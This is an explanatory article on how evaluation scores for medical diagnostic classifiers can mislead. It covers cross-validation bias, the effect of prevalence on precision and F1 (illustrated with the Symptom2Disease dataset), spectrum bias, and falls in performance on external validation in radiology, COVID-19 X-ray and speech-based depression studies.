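It is hard to say which group Symptom2Disease belongs to. Counting words and pairs of words gives thousands of features for 960 training texts, as in radiomics. But the words predict the disease very well, and bias tends to be worst when the features are only weakly related to the outcome. Ahmed's word-counting models also had only one or two settings each to tune. The bias from tuning such models is probably small, but the published scores differ by only a few points, so even a bias of 0.02 would be enough to change the ranking.

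Another simple way to check an entire procedure, whichever scheme it uses, is to shuffle the diagnoses at random and rerun everything, including feature selection, tuning and the choice of the final model. With 24 equally common diseases, the average score over several shuffles should be close to 1/24, or about 4%. If it is clearly higher, the test cases are influencing some of the choices.

### When cross-validation is too pessimistic

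Cross-validation can also underestimate performance. In five-fold cross-validation, each model trains on 80% of the data, but the final model trains on all of it and will usually be a little better. When Varma and Simon simulated data with a real difference between the classes, nested cross-validation gave an estimated error rate of 35.3%, compared with a true rate of 32.0%.

They attribute the gap to training on 39 cases instead of 40, since they left out one case at a time. That may explain part of the gap, but they give the same explanation for an estimate of 54.2% on pure noise, where an extra case can't help because there is nothing to learn. A likelier reason is that their dataset was balanced. Leaving out one case makes its class the smaller one, 19 against 20, which tilts the model towards the wrong class for that case. Stratified folds, which leave out equal numbers from every disease,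 don't have this problem.

*Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, found that the pessimism from smaller training sets can cancel the optimism from tuning when the developer leaves out a certain share of the data. But that share depends on the dataset, the method and the number of models tried, so the developer can't know it in advance.

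### Why the spread across folds misleads

Papers often report a cross-validated score in a form such as 0.98 ± 0.01, where the second number comes from the variation between folds. That number is usually too small to be the margin of error readers take it for, even when nested cross-validation has removed the selection bias.

Cross-validation scores aren't independent, because the models share most of their training data. With five folds, any two models share three-quarters of it, and with ten folds they share eight-ninths. Each case is also a test case for one model and a training case for all the others. If the dataset happens to contain unusually clear descriptions of dengue, all the models will benefit and all their scores will be high. The variation between folds therefore doesn't show whether another dataset of the same size would have given a different result.

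Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, set out the mathematics. For n cases in k folds, the variance of the average error is:

Variance = (1/n) × a + ((n/k − 1)/n) × b + ((n − n/k)/n) × c

Here a is the variance of the error on one case, b is the covariance between the errors on two cases in the same fold, and c is the covariance between the errors on two cases in different folds. The usual formula keeps only the first term. With 1,200 cases and five folds, the weights on a, b and c are about 0.0008, 0.2 and 0.8, so b and c can matter even when they are tiny. If the errors on every pair of cases had a correlation of 0.001, the true variance would be 2.2 times the usual estimate, and a correct interval would be about 1.5 times as wide as the usual one.

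In one simulation, Bates and colleagues used 90 cases with 1,000 features, only four of which were related to the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to bring the miss rate down to 10%.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no variance estimate from a single round of cross-validation is unbiased for every kind of data. Bates and colleagues instead run many more rounds on parts of the data, which gave roughly correct intervals in many of their examples. They call their method nested cross-validation too, but its purpose is to measure uncertainty, not to tune a model.

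For a rough idea of the true margins, Varoquaux offers figures for problems with two classes, based on simulations and brain-imaging data. Nine times out of ten, a cross-validated accuracy should fall within these distances of the true accuracy:

| Cases in the dataset | Margin |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

The simulated classifiers were about 75% accurate. Margins are narrower for near-perfect classifiers, but they can be wider than those in the table if several records come from the same person or if small changes in the training data change the model a lot.

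A paper that reports cross-validation should therefore describe the variation between folds without calling it a confidence interval. An interval from one untouched test set may be wide, but it is easier to interpret and defend, because it concerns a single finished model and needs no assumption about how the folds relate to each other.

### Flaws that every fold shares

Suppose a clinic diagnoses typhoid with a blood test that often comes back positive for patients who instead have another infection. The clinic will record those patients as typhoid cases. In every fold, a classifier that repeats these misdiagnoses will be scored as correct, and one that recognises the other infection will be scored as wrong. Nested cross-validation would estimate the classifier's agreement with the labels quite accurately, but it would not show that the labels were wrong.

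The same goes for anything else all the records share. If a single person wrote all the descriptions in Symptom2Disease, every training and test set would contain that person's idea of how patients talk. If a hospital's scanner leaves a faint mark on images from the intensive care ward, the mark will appear in all five folds, and a model can use it to identify the sickest patients. More folds or repetitions would only produce a steadier estimate of performance on records with the same flaw.

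*Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* states that a cross-validated error rate applies to future patients only if the link between their measurements and their disease is the same as in the existing records. Developers need data on patients from somewhere else to check that condition, because they can't test it by dividing the existing records differently.

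## When the patient mix changes

Diseases won't be equally common at a real clinic, even if every label in the dataset is right and dengue patients everywhere describe dengue in the same way. In Symptom2Disease, dengue accounts for one case in 24. At a clinic, its prevalence, the share of patients who have it, might be close to zero for most of the year and 30% during an outbreak. Precision depends on prevalence and F1 depends on precision, so an F1 from balanced data applies only to a clinic where all the diseases in the dataset are equally common.

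### Precision when a disease is rare

The effect is easiest to see with a classifier that only decides whether a patient has a disease. Suppose its recall and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, are both 0.95. If half of 10,000 people have the disease, it flags 4,750 of them, along with 250 people who don't have it. Of the 5,000 people flagged, 4,750 have the disease, so precision is also 0.95.

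Now suppose only 1% of the 10,000 people have the disease. The classifier detects 95 of the 100 who have it, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms. Precision is 95/590, or 0.16, and F1 is 0.28, even though the classifier is as accurate as before for both people with the disease and people without it.

For a prevalence p, a recall R and a specificity S, the formulas are:

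Precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)(1 − S))

F1 = 2pR / (pR + (1 − p)(1 − S) + p)

The second is a rearranged version of one in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021). With recall and specificity both at 0.95, they give:

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
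| 1% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Accuracy is 0.95 in every row because the classifier correctly classifies 95% of each group. Macro F1, averaged over the classes "disease" and "no disease", drops from 0.95 at 50% prevalence to 0.62 at 1%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that the F1 for each class still depends on prevalence, so averaging over classes doesn't remove the problem.

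To keep a precision of 0.95 at 1% prevalence, this classifier would have to raise no more than about one false alarm per 2,000 people without the disease. A small balanced test can't confirm a rate that low. For any one disease, 230 of the 240 texts in a Symptom2Disease test describe a different disease, and even if none of them raises a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.6%. Malaria had a perfect score in Ahmed's test. If malaria made up 1% of patients and the rest had the same mix of diseases as the test set, its precision could still be as low as 0.39, even with perfect recall.

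Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect outside medicine. Their detector searches stock-market futures prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements, and its finds can be checked against official calendars. They ran it on three sets of dates. Every date in the first set had an announcement, so precision was bound to be 1.00. In the second set, 82% of dates had one, and precision was 0.91. In the third, only 10.5% did, and precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 calculated from that set's prevalence and recall. The detector raised false alarms on about a third of the dates without an announcement, which testing on the first set alone could not have revealed.

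### Dengue at 1% of patients

With many diseases, false alarms can come from any of them, so each needs its own prevalence and its own error rate. Let p(j) be the prevalence of disease j, and let r(j→i) be the share of patients with disease j whom the classifier labels with disease i. Then:

Precision for i = p(i) × r(i→i) / sum over all j of p(j) × r(j→i)

Opitz describes the same operation on the confusion matrix. Multiplying all the counts for one true disease by the same factor changes how common that disease is, but not the proportions of right and wrong answers among its cases.

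To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose dengue makes up 1% of a clinic's patients, and the four diseases Ahmed's fine-tuned model mistook for dengue each make up 10%.

| True disease | Patients per 1,000 (assumed) | Labelled dengue in Ahmed's test | Expected dengue labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue | 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 |
| Typhoid | 100 | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| Allergy | 100 | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| Fungal infection | 100 | 1 of 10 | 10 |
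| Cervical spondylosis | 100 | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| The other 19 diseases | 590 | 0 of 190 | 0 |

Only eight of the 48 dengue labels would be right. Precision falls from 0.667 to 0.17, and F1 from 0.727 to 0.28.

The result is very uncertain because each error rate is based on only ten texts. One error in ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. Dengue's precision would be 0.29 if the true rate were 5% for all four diseases, and 0.09 if it were 20%. Dengue is also the running example because it had the most false alarms in this test, so a second test would probably find somewhat fewer.

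A change in prevalence can also raise precision. In an outbreak where 30% of patients had dengue and 2% had each of the four other diseases, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.97 for dengue. Balanced data therefore overstates precision only for diseases that are rarer in the clinic than the ones the classifier mistakes for them.

The macro average would hardly reflect any of this. If the other 19 diseases share the remaining 59% of patients equally, Ahmed's list of errors gives a macro F1 of 0.939 in the assumed clinic, compared with 0.955 on the balanced test.

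### Why the error rates change too

All these calculations assume that a classifier's error rates among patients with each disease are the same in the clinic as in the test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat recall and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes", though it adds that they can vary in practice. Whether this approximation is good enough depends on how the test cases were selected.

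Recall for a disease is an average over mild and severe cases, early and late ones, and patients who also have a second illness. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of typical dengue patients and 60% of atypical ones. Its recall is 0.95 on a test set with only typical patients, but 0.78 in a clinic where half the dengue patients are atypical.

One of Ahmed's invented patients shows how the model might misdiagnose an early case. From the full text, which describes painful swelling in the joints, a stiff neck, weak muscles and difficulty walking, the model gave arthritis a probability of 98.69%. When Ahmed removed the swelling, which a patient might not have yet, arthritis dropped to 8.18% and a neck disorder became the top prediction at 39.01%. Removing any one symptom from the malaria text, however, changed the probability by at most 0.02 percentage points. These are two of only four texts,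 all written by Ahmed, so they can't show how common either pattern is.

Symptom datasets are likely to contain mostly typical cases, and the way some are built guarantees it. For *Bengali Descriptive Symptoms-to-Disease Identification Dataset*, Rahman (2026) built patient-style descriptions from sources such as medical reports, blogs and forums, then assigned diseases by matching symptom keywords to known conditions. A dengue patient who mentioned none of the expected symptoms could not have entered that dataset as a dengue case. Matching how often each disease occurs doesn't solve this problem. For *Disease and symptoms dataset 2023*, Stark (2025) generated about 246,000 rows covering 773 diseases, with more rows for more common diseases, but the patients are still artificial.

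In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test can look falsely good unless the study includes a broad enough range of people both with and without the disease. Their examples were two blood tests, carcinoembryonic antigen and nitro-blue tetrazolium, which had seemed promising at first and then disappointed doctors. Researchers now call this spectrum bias or the spectrum effect. Case-control studies are especially prone to it because they recruit people known to have the disease separately from people known not to have it. According to UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, such studies tend to pick people whose condition is more clear-cut than in practice. A balanced dataset resembles a case-control study with 24 groups, since someone decided in advance how many cases of each disease to include.

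*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's accuracy depends on the patient mix. Many diseases lie on a continuum, as diabetes does with blood sugar, and every measurement has some error, so the people a test gets wrong are those near the cut-off. A study that compares obvious cases with obviously healthy people has hardly anyone near the cut-off, so the test makes few errors.

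They illustrate it with an imaginary test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats. One study takes 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a recall and specificity of 97%. A second study tests a general population and finds 72% and 92%. The precision for a family doctor, 10% of whose patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, works out like this:

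| Figures used | Precision |
|---|---|
| First study, with its own 40% prevalence | 0.96 |
| First study, recalculated for 10% prevalence | 0.78 |
| Second study, 10% prevalence | 0.50 |

Correcting for prevalence alone removes less than half of the error. The rest arises because the first study's patients were too easy to tell apart.

### How large the spectrum effect is

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) estimated how such study designs affect published results, using 487 studies of medical tests from 31 meta-analyses. They compared diagnostic odds ratios. A test's diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. When recall and specificity are both 0.95, those odds are 19 and 1/19, so the ratio is 361.

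Rutjes and colleagues found that studies comparing severe cases with healthy people had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies that recruited patients from clinical practice. Only five studies used that design, and the 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the true effect could be very large or absent. Other case-control designs had a ratio of 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4). This work extended a study by Lijmer and colleagues, who had found a ratio of 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) for case-control studies. The earlier interval is narrower partly because Lijmer's team assumed that a design flaw has the same effect on every test, while Rutjes's team allowed the effect to vary.

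These ratios correspond to small drops in recall and specificity. If the two are kept equal, dividing 361 by 3.0 lowers both from 0.95 to 0.92, and dividing it by 4.9 lowers them to 0.90. Most doctors would still call that a good test. At 1% prevalence, though, precision would fall from 0.16 to 0.10 or 0.08, because when nearly everyone is free of the disease, even a small increase in the false-alarm rate adds many false positives relative to the true ones.

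A later review, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013), found consistent evidence that case-control designs, disease severity and prevalence affect measured accuracy, and that the effects are generally stronger for recall than for specificity. Individual tests can differ considerably from the average. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms (presumably measured by the odds ratio, since a percentage could hardly rise that much). But when *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* excluded four studies with separately recruited controls, the remaining five gave much the same results.

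*Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a meta-analysis of programs that look for dying bone in the hip, found higher scores in studies whose controls had other diseases than in studies with healthy controls, even though the first task should be harder. The four studies whose controls had other diseases had a pooled recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.96, compared with 0.89 and 0.93 for the eight with healthy controls. The two groups of studies tested different programs, so the choice of controls may not be the reason for the difference. Even so, nobody can correct a score for spectrum bias by subtracting a standard amount.

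A test's error rates also vary between ordinary clinical settings. In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) found a significant association between prevalence and either recall or specificity in eight of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern for specificity, and higher recall where prevalence was higher. This is probably because hospitals with many cases of a disease also see more advanced cases and more people with conditions that resemble it.

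A rise in specificity would partly protect precision in low-prevalence settings. If recall falls from 0.95 to 0.85 in a clinic with 1% prevalence but specificity rises from 0.95 to 0.98, precision is 0.30, compared with 0.16 if both had stayed at 0.95. It would be rash to count on such a rise for a classifier trained on Symptom2Disease, because the pattern comes from tests of real patients at different points on the same referral path. A compiled dataset is more like the imaginary study with orthopaedic controls, where specificity was lower in practice.

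In Symptom2Disease, the "controls" for dengue include both typhoid and malaria, which a doctor would also consider, and acne and varicose veins, which are easy to rule out. Ahmed classes only five of the other 23 diseases as infections with fever. One would expect more false dengue labels among those five, and therefore worse results in a fever clinic. Ahmed's test doesn't show that pattern, since only one of the four false dengue labels came from the fever group (typhoid), but four errors are too few to settle the question.

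### Patients whose disease is not on the list

Ahmed's model labels every text with one of 24 diseases, and influenza isn't among them. A patient with influenza who describes their symptoms will therefore get a wrong label, and so will a healthy person who is worried. The test set has no texts from such people, so the published score doesn't reflect these errors, however many the model would make at a clinic.

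If a fifth of a clinic's patients have a condition that isn't among the 24 listed diseases, accuracy cannot exceed 80%. Recall for the listed diseases stays the same because it counts only patients who have them, but precision falls because every other patient becomes a false alarm for one of them. Suppose that, in the assumed clinic with 48 dengue labels per 1,000 patients, 200 of the 590 patients with other conditions have influenza and the model labels half of them as dengue. That adds 100 false alarms and lowers dengue's precision from 0.17 to 0.05. The number of influenza patients and the share labeled as dengue are both guesses, and Symptom2Disease can't be used to measure that share because it has no influenza texts.

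The model's probabilities offer only limited protection, since they always add up to 100% across the 24 listed diseases. A developer could set the program to give no answer when its top probability is low. This would have worked for the arthritis text without the swelling, where the top probability was 39%, but not for the psoriasis text without the scales, where the model gave impetigo a probability of almost 100%. An unlisted disease might produce either a low or a high top probability.

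Adding "none of these" as a 25th answer is a better idea, but the developer would then need training and test cases that resemble the unlisted patients a clinic sees. Ahmed calls the closed list a limitation and considers extending such models to the thousands of diseases in standard medical coding systems an open problem. A longer list would leave fewer patients unlisted but would add many rare diseases, for which precision is hardest to maintain.

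### When balanced data can be reweighted

Collecting equal numbers of cases is still a sensible way to measure recall for rare diseases. A random sample of 240 patients from a clinic where 1% have dengue would include two or three dengue cases on average, with a 9% chance of including none. Finding ten would take about 1,000 patients. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues faced this problem when they evaluated hearing tests for children starting school (*Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, 2016). Hearing loss was so rare that they felt they had to recruit cases and controls separately, even though they knew that this design is open to spectrum bias and cannot measure precision directly.

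Macro recall measured on balanced data doesn't change if only the prevalence of the diseases changes. Opitz shows that with K diseases, such a change can move macro precision by almost 1 − 1/K, which is 0.96 for 24 diseases. If a paper has to lead with one figure from balanced data, macro recall is therefore a better choice than macro F1.

Precision can be corrected after the evaluation. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends adjusting it to the real frequency of the disease, or plotting it against a range of frequencies when the real one is uncertain. For a classifier that covers many diseases, this requires the full confusion matrix or a list of errors like Ahmed's.

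A clinic can reweight the classifier's answers as well as its score. For a model trained on balanced data, one multiplies each disease's probability by its prevalence at the clinic, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a patient these probabilities:

| Disease | Model's probability | Assumed prevalence | Reweighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue | 0.60 | 1% | 0.13 |
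| Typhoid | 0.30 | 10% | 0.65 |
| Allergy | 0.10 | 10% | 0.22 |

The leading diagnosis changes from dengue to typhoid. Across many patients, this would remove many false dengue labels, but the classifier would also miss more people who have dengue. That may be a bad tradeoff for a dangerous disease, and a doctor would probably rather see the 13% than only the word "typhoid".

Reweighting the probabilities works only if they were calibrated for balanced data, which Ahmed did not check. It also barely changes overconfident probabilities. The classifier gave the psoriasis text without the scales a 99.59% probability of impetigo and a 0.12% probability of psoriasis. Even if psoriasis were 20 times as common as impetigo at some clinic, the reweighted probability of impetigo would still be about 98%. Recalculating precision from the confusion matrix doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but it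 does need error rates estimated from far more than ten cases per disease, because any inaccuracy in a common disease's error rate is multiplied by the large number of patients who have it.

Both repairs also need the clinic's prevalences, which for dengue may be out of date within weeks. And both assume that the clinic's patients with each disease resemble those in the dataset. An analyst can also give mild cases more weight if the dataset includes some and marks them as mild. But if it has no influenza or mild dengue cases, the analyst would need new patients to measure the classifier's error rates on them.

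## What happened on other patients

Many teams have tested a finished classifier, most often one that reads scans, on patients from another hospital. They usually report AUC instead of F1. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike precision and F1, AUC doesn't depend on prevalence. If it is lower at another hospital, the disease being rarer there can't alone explain the drop, although patients with and without the disease may be harder to tell apart there.

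### How often scores fall

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms that diagnose diseases from scans using deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Seventy of them did at least slightly worse on external data. The percentages in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a news report on the review, correspond to these numbers:

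| Change in AUC on external data | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 | 1% |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 | 3% |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 | 47% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

In external tests, about half of the algorithms either beat their internal AUC or fell short of it by less than 0.05. But AUC fell by 0.05 or more for 42 algorithms and rose by at least that much for only four, so chance can't be the main reason for the falls. Chance may well explain individual cases, because the external datasets tended to be smaller than the development datasets. A model with a true AUC of 0.90 will score 0.85 or less about 6% of the time when the test has 50 patients with the disease and 50 without.

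Yu and colleagues found no study characteristics that went with larger falls in performance, so a reader can't easily tell from a paper which models will do well elsewhere. Only three of the 83 studies they reviewed collected any data prospectively, meaning that the researchers planned the study before gathering the cases. If there is publication bias here too, the true share of models whose performance fell is higher than 81%.

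A higher external score isn't always good news either. It may come from leakage or an unrepresentative dataset, according to a summary of the review by the Radiological Society of North America. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson cites one external dataset, a public collection of breast ultrasound images, that contained very straightforward cases.

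Later reviews of other fields found a similar pattern, though on less evidence. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies of programs that detect Parkinson's disease from brain scans, voice recordings, handwriting, gait and other data. The median accuracy was 95.3%. Only 20 studies tested a model on an independent dataset, and ten of those gave internal and external figures that could be compared. Performance was lower on the external data in eight of the ten and higher in two. A model based on body-fluid markers had an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation but 0.72 on patients from the University of Pennsylvania. A network that combined several types of data had an accuracy of 97.5% internally and about 96% on each of two other groups of patients.

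Pinto Neto and Pinho acknowledge that ten comparisons are too few to estimate a typical fall. They also chose the most-cited papers in each category, so their percentages may not hold for the whole field. Their best argument for suspicion is that accuracy was above 90% for every type of data. It seems unlikely that voices, brain waves, handwriting and blood all separate Parkinson's patients from other people almost perfectly, and more plausible that similar faults in the studies raised all the scores.

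*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) covers 78 studies of programs that identify which standard view of a fetus an image shows. This task is not diagnosis, but the images vary between hospitals in similar ways to diagnostic images. In the 27 studies with an external test, accuracy fell by a median of 0.064, and the middle half of the falls were between 0.031 and 0.118.

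### Scores that held up

In some fields, external scores have been about as good as internal ones. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, found three external tests. AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 in the first and from 0.849 to 0.861 in the second, and fell from 0.885 to 0.880 in the third. However, the second model was poorly calibrated on the new patients, and neither AUC nor F1 measures calibration.

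Two meta-analyses compared studies with external validation to studies without it. For macular degeneration, an eye disease, *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* gives a pooled recall of 0.91 with external validation and 0.90 without. For lupus, an autoimmune disease, *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* gives 0.90 with and 0.92 without. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show how much recall any single model lost. Recall also varied so widely across the nine externally validated lupus studies that in a new study of that kind it could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.99.

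How much a model's score falls on new patients depends heavily on the task. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) had AI agents build medical prediction models and tested some of them on a different population. On two sepsis tasks, the models kept only 34% to 67% of their original scores, but on a task with intensive-care patients from new hospitals, they kept nearly their full scores. How a model is built seems to matter too. On one pair of datasets, models from two agents designed for research kept about 85% of their scores, while models from two coding agents kept 97% to 99%.

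### Hospital markings in COVID-19 X-rays

The clearest explanation of a large fall in performance comes from the pandemic, when hundreds of teams trained programs to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for papers from the first nine months of 2020 and examined the 61 that documented their methods well enough. The X-ray programs had accuracies from 0.88 to 0.99, but the reviewers judged none of the models in the 61 papers fit for clinical use.

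Forty-seven papers had only internal validation. Thirteen reported an external test, but in one of them the team had unknowingly tested its model on images from its training data. The public collection it used for testing included the two collections it had used for training.

Many teams took their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another. In some papers, the patients without COVID-19 were children, so a network could score well just by detecting age. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut. It predicts the label in one dataset but is not a sign of the disease.

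DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested this experimentally in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They built a dataset like those in the published papers. Its 408 COVID-19 X-rays came from figures in scientific articles and other online sources, while its 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources was therefore enough to identify the label. They built a second dataset that should have been much less prone to this problem, because all its images came from the same Spanish region.

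DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Both networks had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Since guessing gives 0.5, they lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. Collecting all the Spanish images in one region had not helped. The images without COVID-19 still came from one hospital and those with COVID-19 from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

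Maps of the image areas that most influenced the networks often highlighted the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body, and the style of these letters differed between sources. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped these markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the patient without the disease, and fell from over 99.9% to about 99% for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The position of the shoulders also influenced the networks, because the two sources had positioned patients differently.

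This is strong evidence, because changing the marker changes nothing about the patient's lungs. However, DeGrave and colleagues tested networks they had trained themselves, following the approach of the published papers, rather than the published models. The networks may also have learned some real signs of disease, because the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs.

External validation would not catch every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or back, about as well on the other dataset as on their own. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that relies partly on sex will look better than it should at both. A good external score is therefore weaker evidence when the second hospital collects its images the same way as the first.

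Researchers can also look for shortcuts without a second hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network can recognise many of these patients by the drain. But patients with a drain have already been diagnosed. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that scores on two large public X-ray datasets fell when images with drains were left out.

### Depression from speech

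Sound recordings have similar problems. *The Illusion of Detection* (Sha, Qualter and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 25 studies from a systematic review of programs that detect depression from a person's voice. The reported accuracies range from 0.54 to 0.99, with a median of 0.83. Twenty of the studies used the same dataset of 189 interviews, so a peculiarity of that dataset could affect most of these results.

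Twelve of the 25 studies had leakage or a high risk of it, usually because the same speakers were in both the training and test data. The evidence is stronger for some than for others. One study's published code put the same speakers in both sets, while two other studies are suspect because their training and validation results match suspiciously well. Only one of the 25 studies averaged its results over several random seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices), so the other 24 may have reported a lucky run.

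To measure the effect of shared speakers, Sha and colleagues cut recordings in half, trained on first halves and tested on second halves. Their classifier finds the five most similar training recordings and gives the new one the majority label. In one condition the test speakers were all new. In the other, a speaker's first half could be in the training data and the second half in the test. Averaged over 50 runs, the results were:

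| Speakers | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new in the test | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Shared between training and test | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Recall for depression rose by 0.18, but accuracy rose by only 0.02. About one in eight people in the data was depressed, so recall for depression has a weight of about one eighth in the accuracy. Reporting only accuracy would make this leak look harmless. On a balanced dataset, the same change would have raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64.

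Accuracy in single runs ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. This type of classifier has no random starting point, so the spread must come from which speakers were in the training and test data. Averaging over seeds helps here mainly because it averages over different splits.

Sha and colleagues then trained new classifiers on Bridge2AI, a dataset of 833 people from five specialist clinics in North America, and kept the test speakers separate. They judged the results by Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. For depression, the averages were:

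| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Support vector machine | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Always answering "not depressed" | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a simple calculation included for comparison. All four classifiers performed close to chance, and the two with the highest accuracy mostly predicted "not depressed". Results for anxiety and loneliness were no better.

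The team retested the approach on Bridge2AI without running any of the 25 published models, so this isn't external validation in the strict sense. Most of the published studies used interviews, while the reported Bridge2AI results come from people reading a set passage aloud, which gives them less chance to sound hesitant or flat. Many Bridge2AI participants were at the clinics for voice or neurological disorders, which could hide any effect of depression on their speech. Sha and colleagues accept that speech may still be useful.

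Leakage also explains less of the published results than the count of 12 suggests. The median Youden's J, calculated from the figures Sha and colleagues list, is 0.63 for the 12 studies with leakage or a high risk of it, and 0.66 for the other 13. The group of 12 includes four of the five highest values, but also the lowest. In the team's own experiment, shared speakers raised J from 0.11 to 0.28, which is far below most published values. The experiment was deliberately cautious, and any of the 13 studies could have an undetected leak. Still, something other than shared speakers probably contributed, such as lucky splits, choosing the best of many models, or a real signal in interviews that is absent when people read aloud.

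### Telling the causes apart

A model can score lower on other patients even if its internal score was calculated correctly. For example, it can be right for 95% of the patients at one hospital and 80% at another. One of the researchers in a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays told AuntMinnie that performance dropped significantly at three of five test sites (*How well does imaging AI perform in the real world?*). If an inflated internal score were the only problem, we would expect a similar drop at all five.

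In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, nine neural networks that detect heart murmurs had internal AUCs between about 0.82 and 0.90, but their external results differed sharply between two datasets. Two simpler models did worst, finding no murmurs in one external dataset and scoring AUCs of 0.31 and 0.32 on the other. AUCs that far below 0.5 mean the models tended to rank recordings without a murmur above recordings with one. Perhaps some feature associated with murmurs in the training data was associated with their absence in that dataset.

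Leakage and model selection can make the internal score too high even for the original hospital, so the score can fall elsewhere even if the hospitals don't differ. In Demircioğlu's radiomics study, choosing the best of many models was enough to produce a fall of more than 0.08 in F1. Researchers can isolate the effect of leakage by running the same model on the same data with and without the suspected link, as Sha and colleagues did. To separate both faults from other causes, they can test the finished model on new patients from the original hospital. If the model matches its internal score on those patients but does worse at other hospitals, the internal score was sound and differences between the hospitals explain the fall.

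**Patient mix.** Researchers can compare similar patients at the two hospitals. If the gap disappears, patient mix explains it. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses a model of the original patients to find similar patients at the new hospital or give them more weight. The paper tested a model developed at four hospitals on patients at a fifth, and a gap remained after matching. It suggests that patients with the same measurements may have had different outcomes at the fifth hospital. Matching uses only recorded measurements, so unrecorded differences between the patients could also explain the gap.

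**Equipment.** *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) trained a model on images from one site, then tested whether it failed at other sites because their probes had a different shape. When the external test was repeated using only images from the same type of probe, performance was still far below the internal score, so probe shape explained at most part of the gap. Other machine settings could also have contributed.

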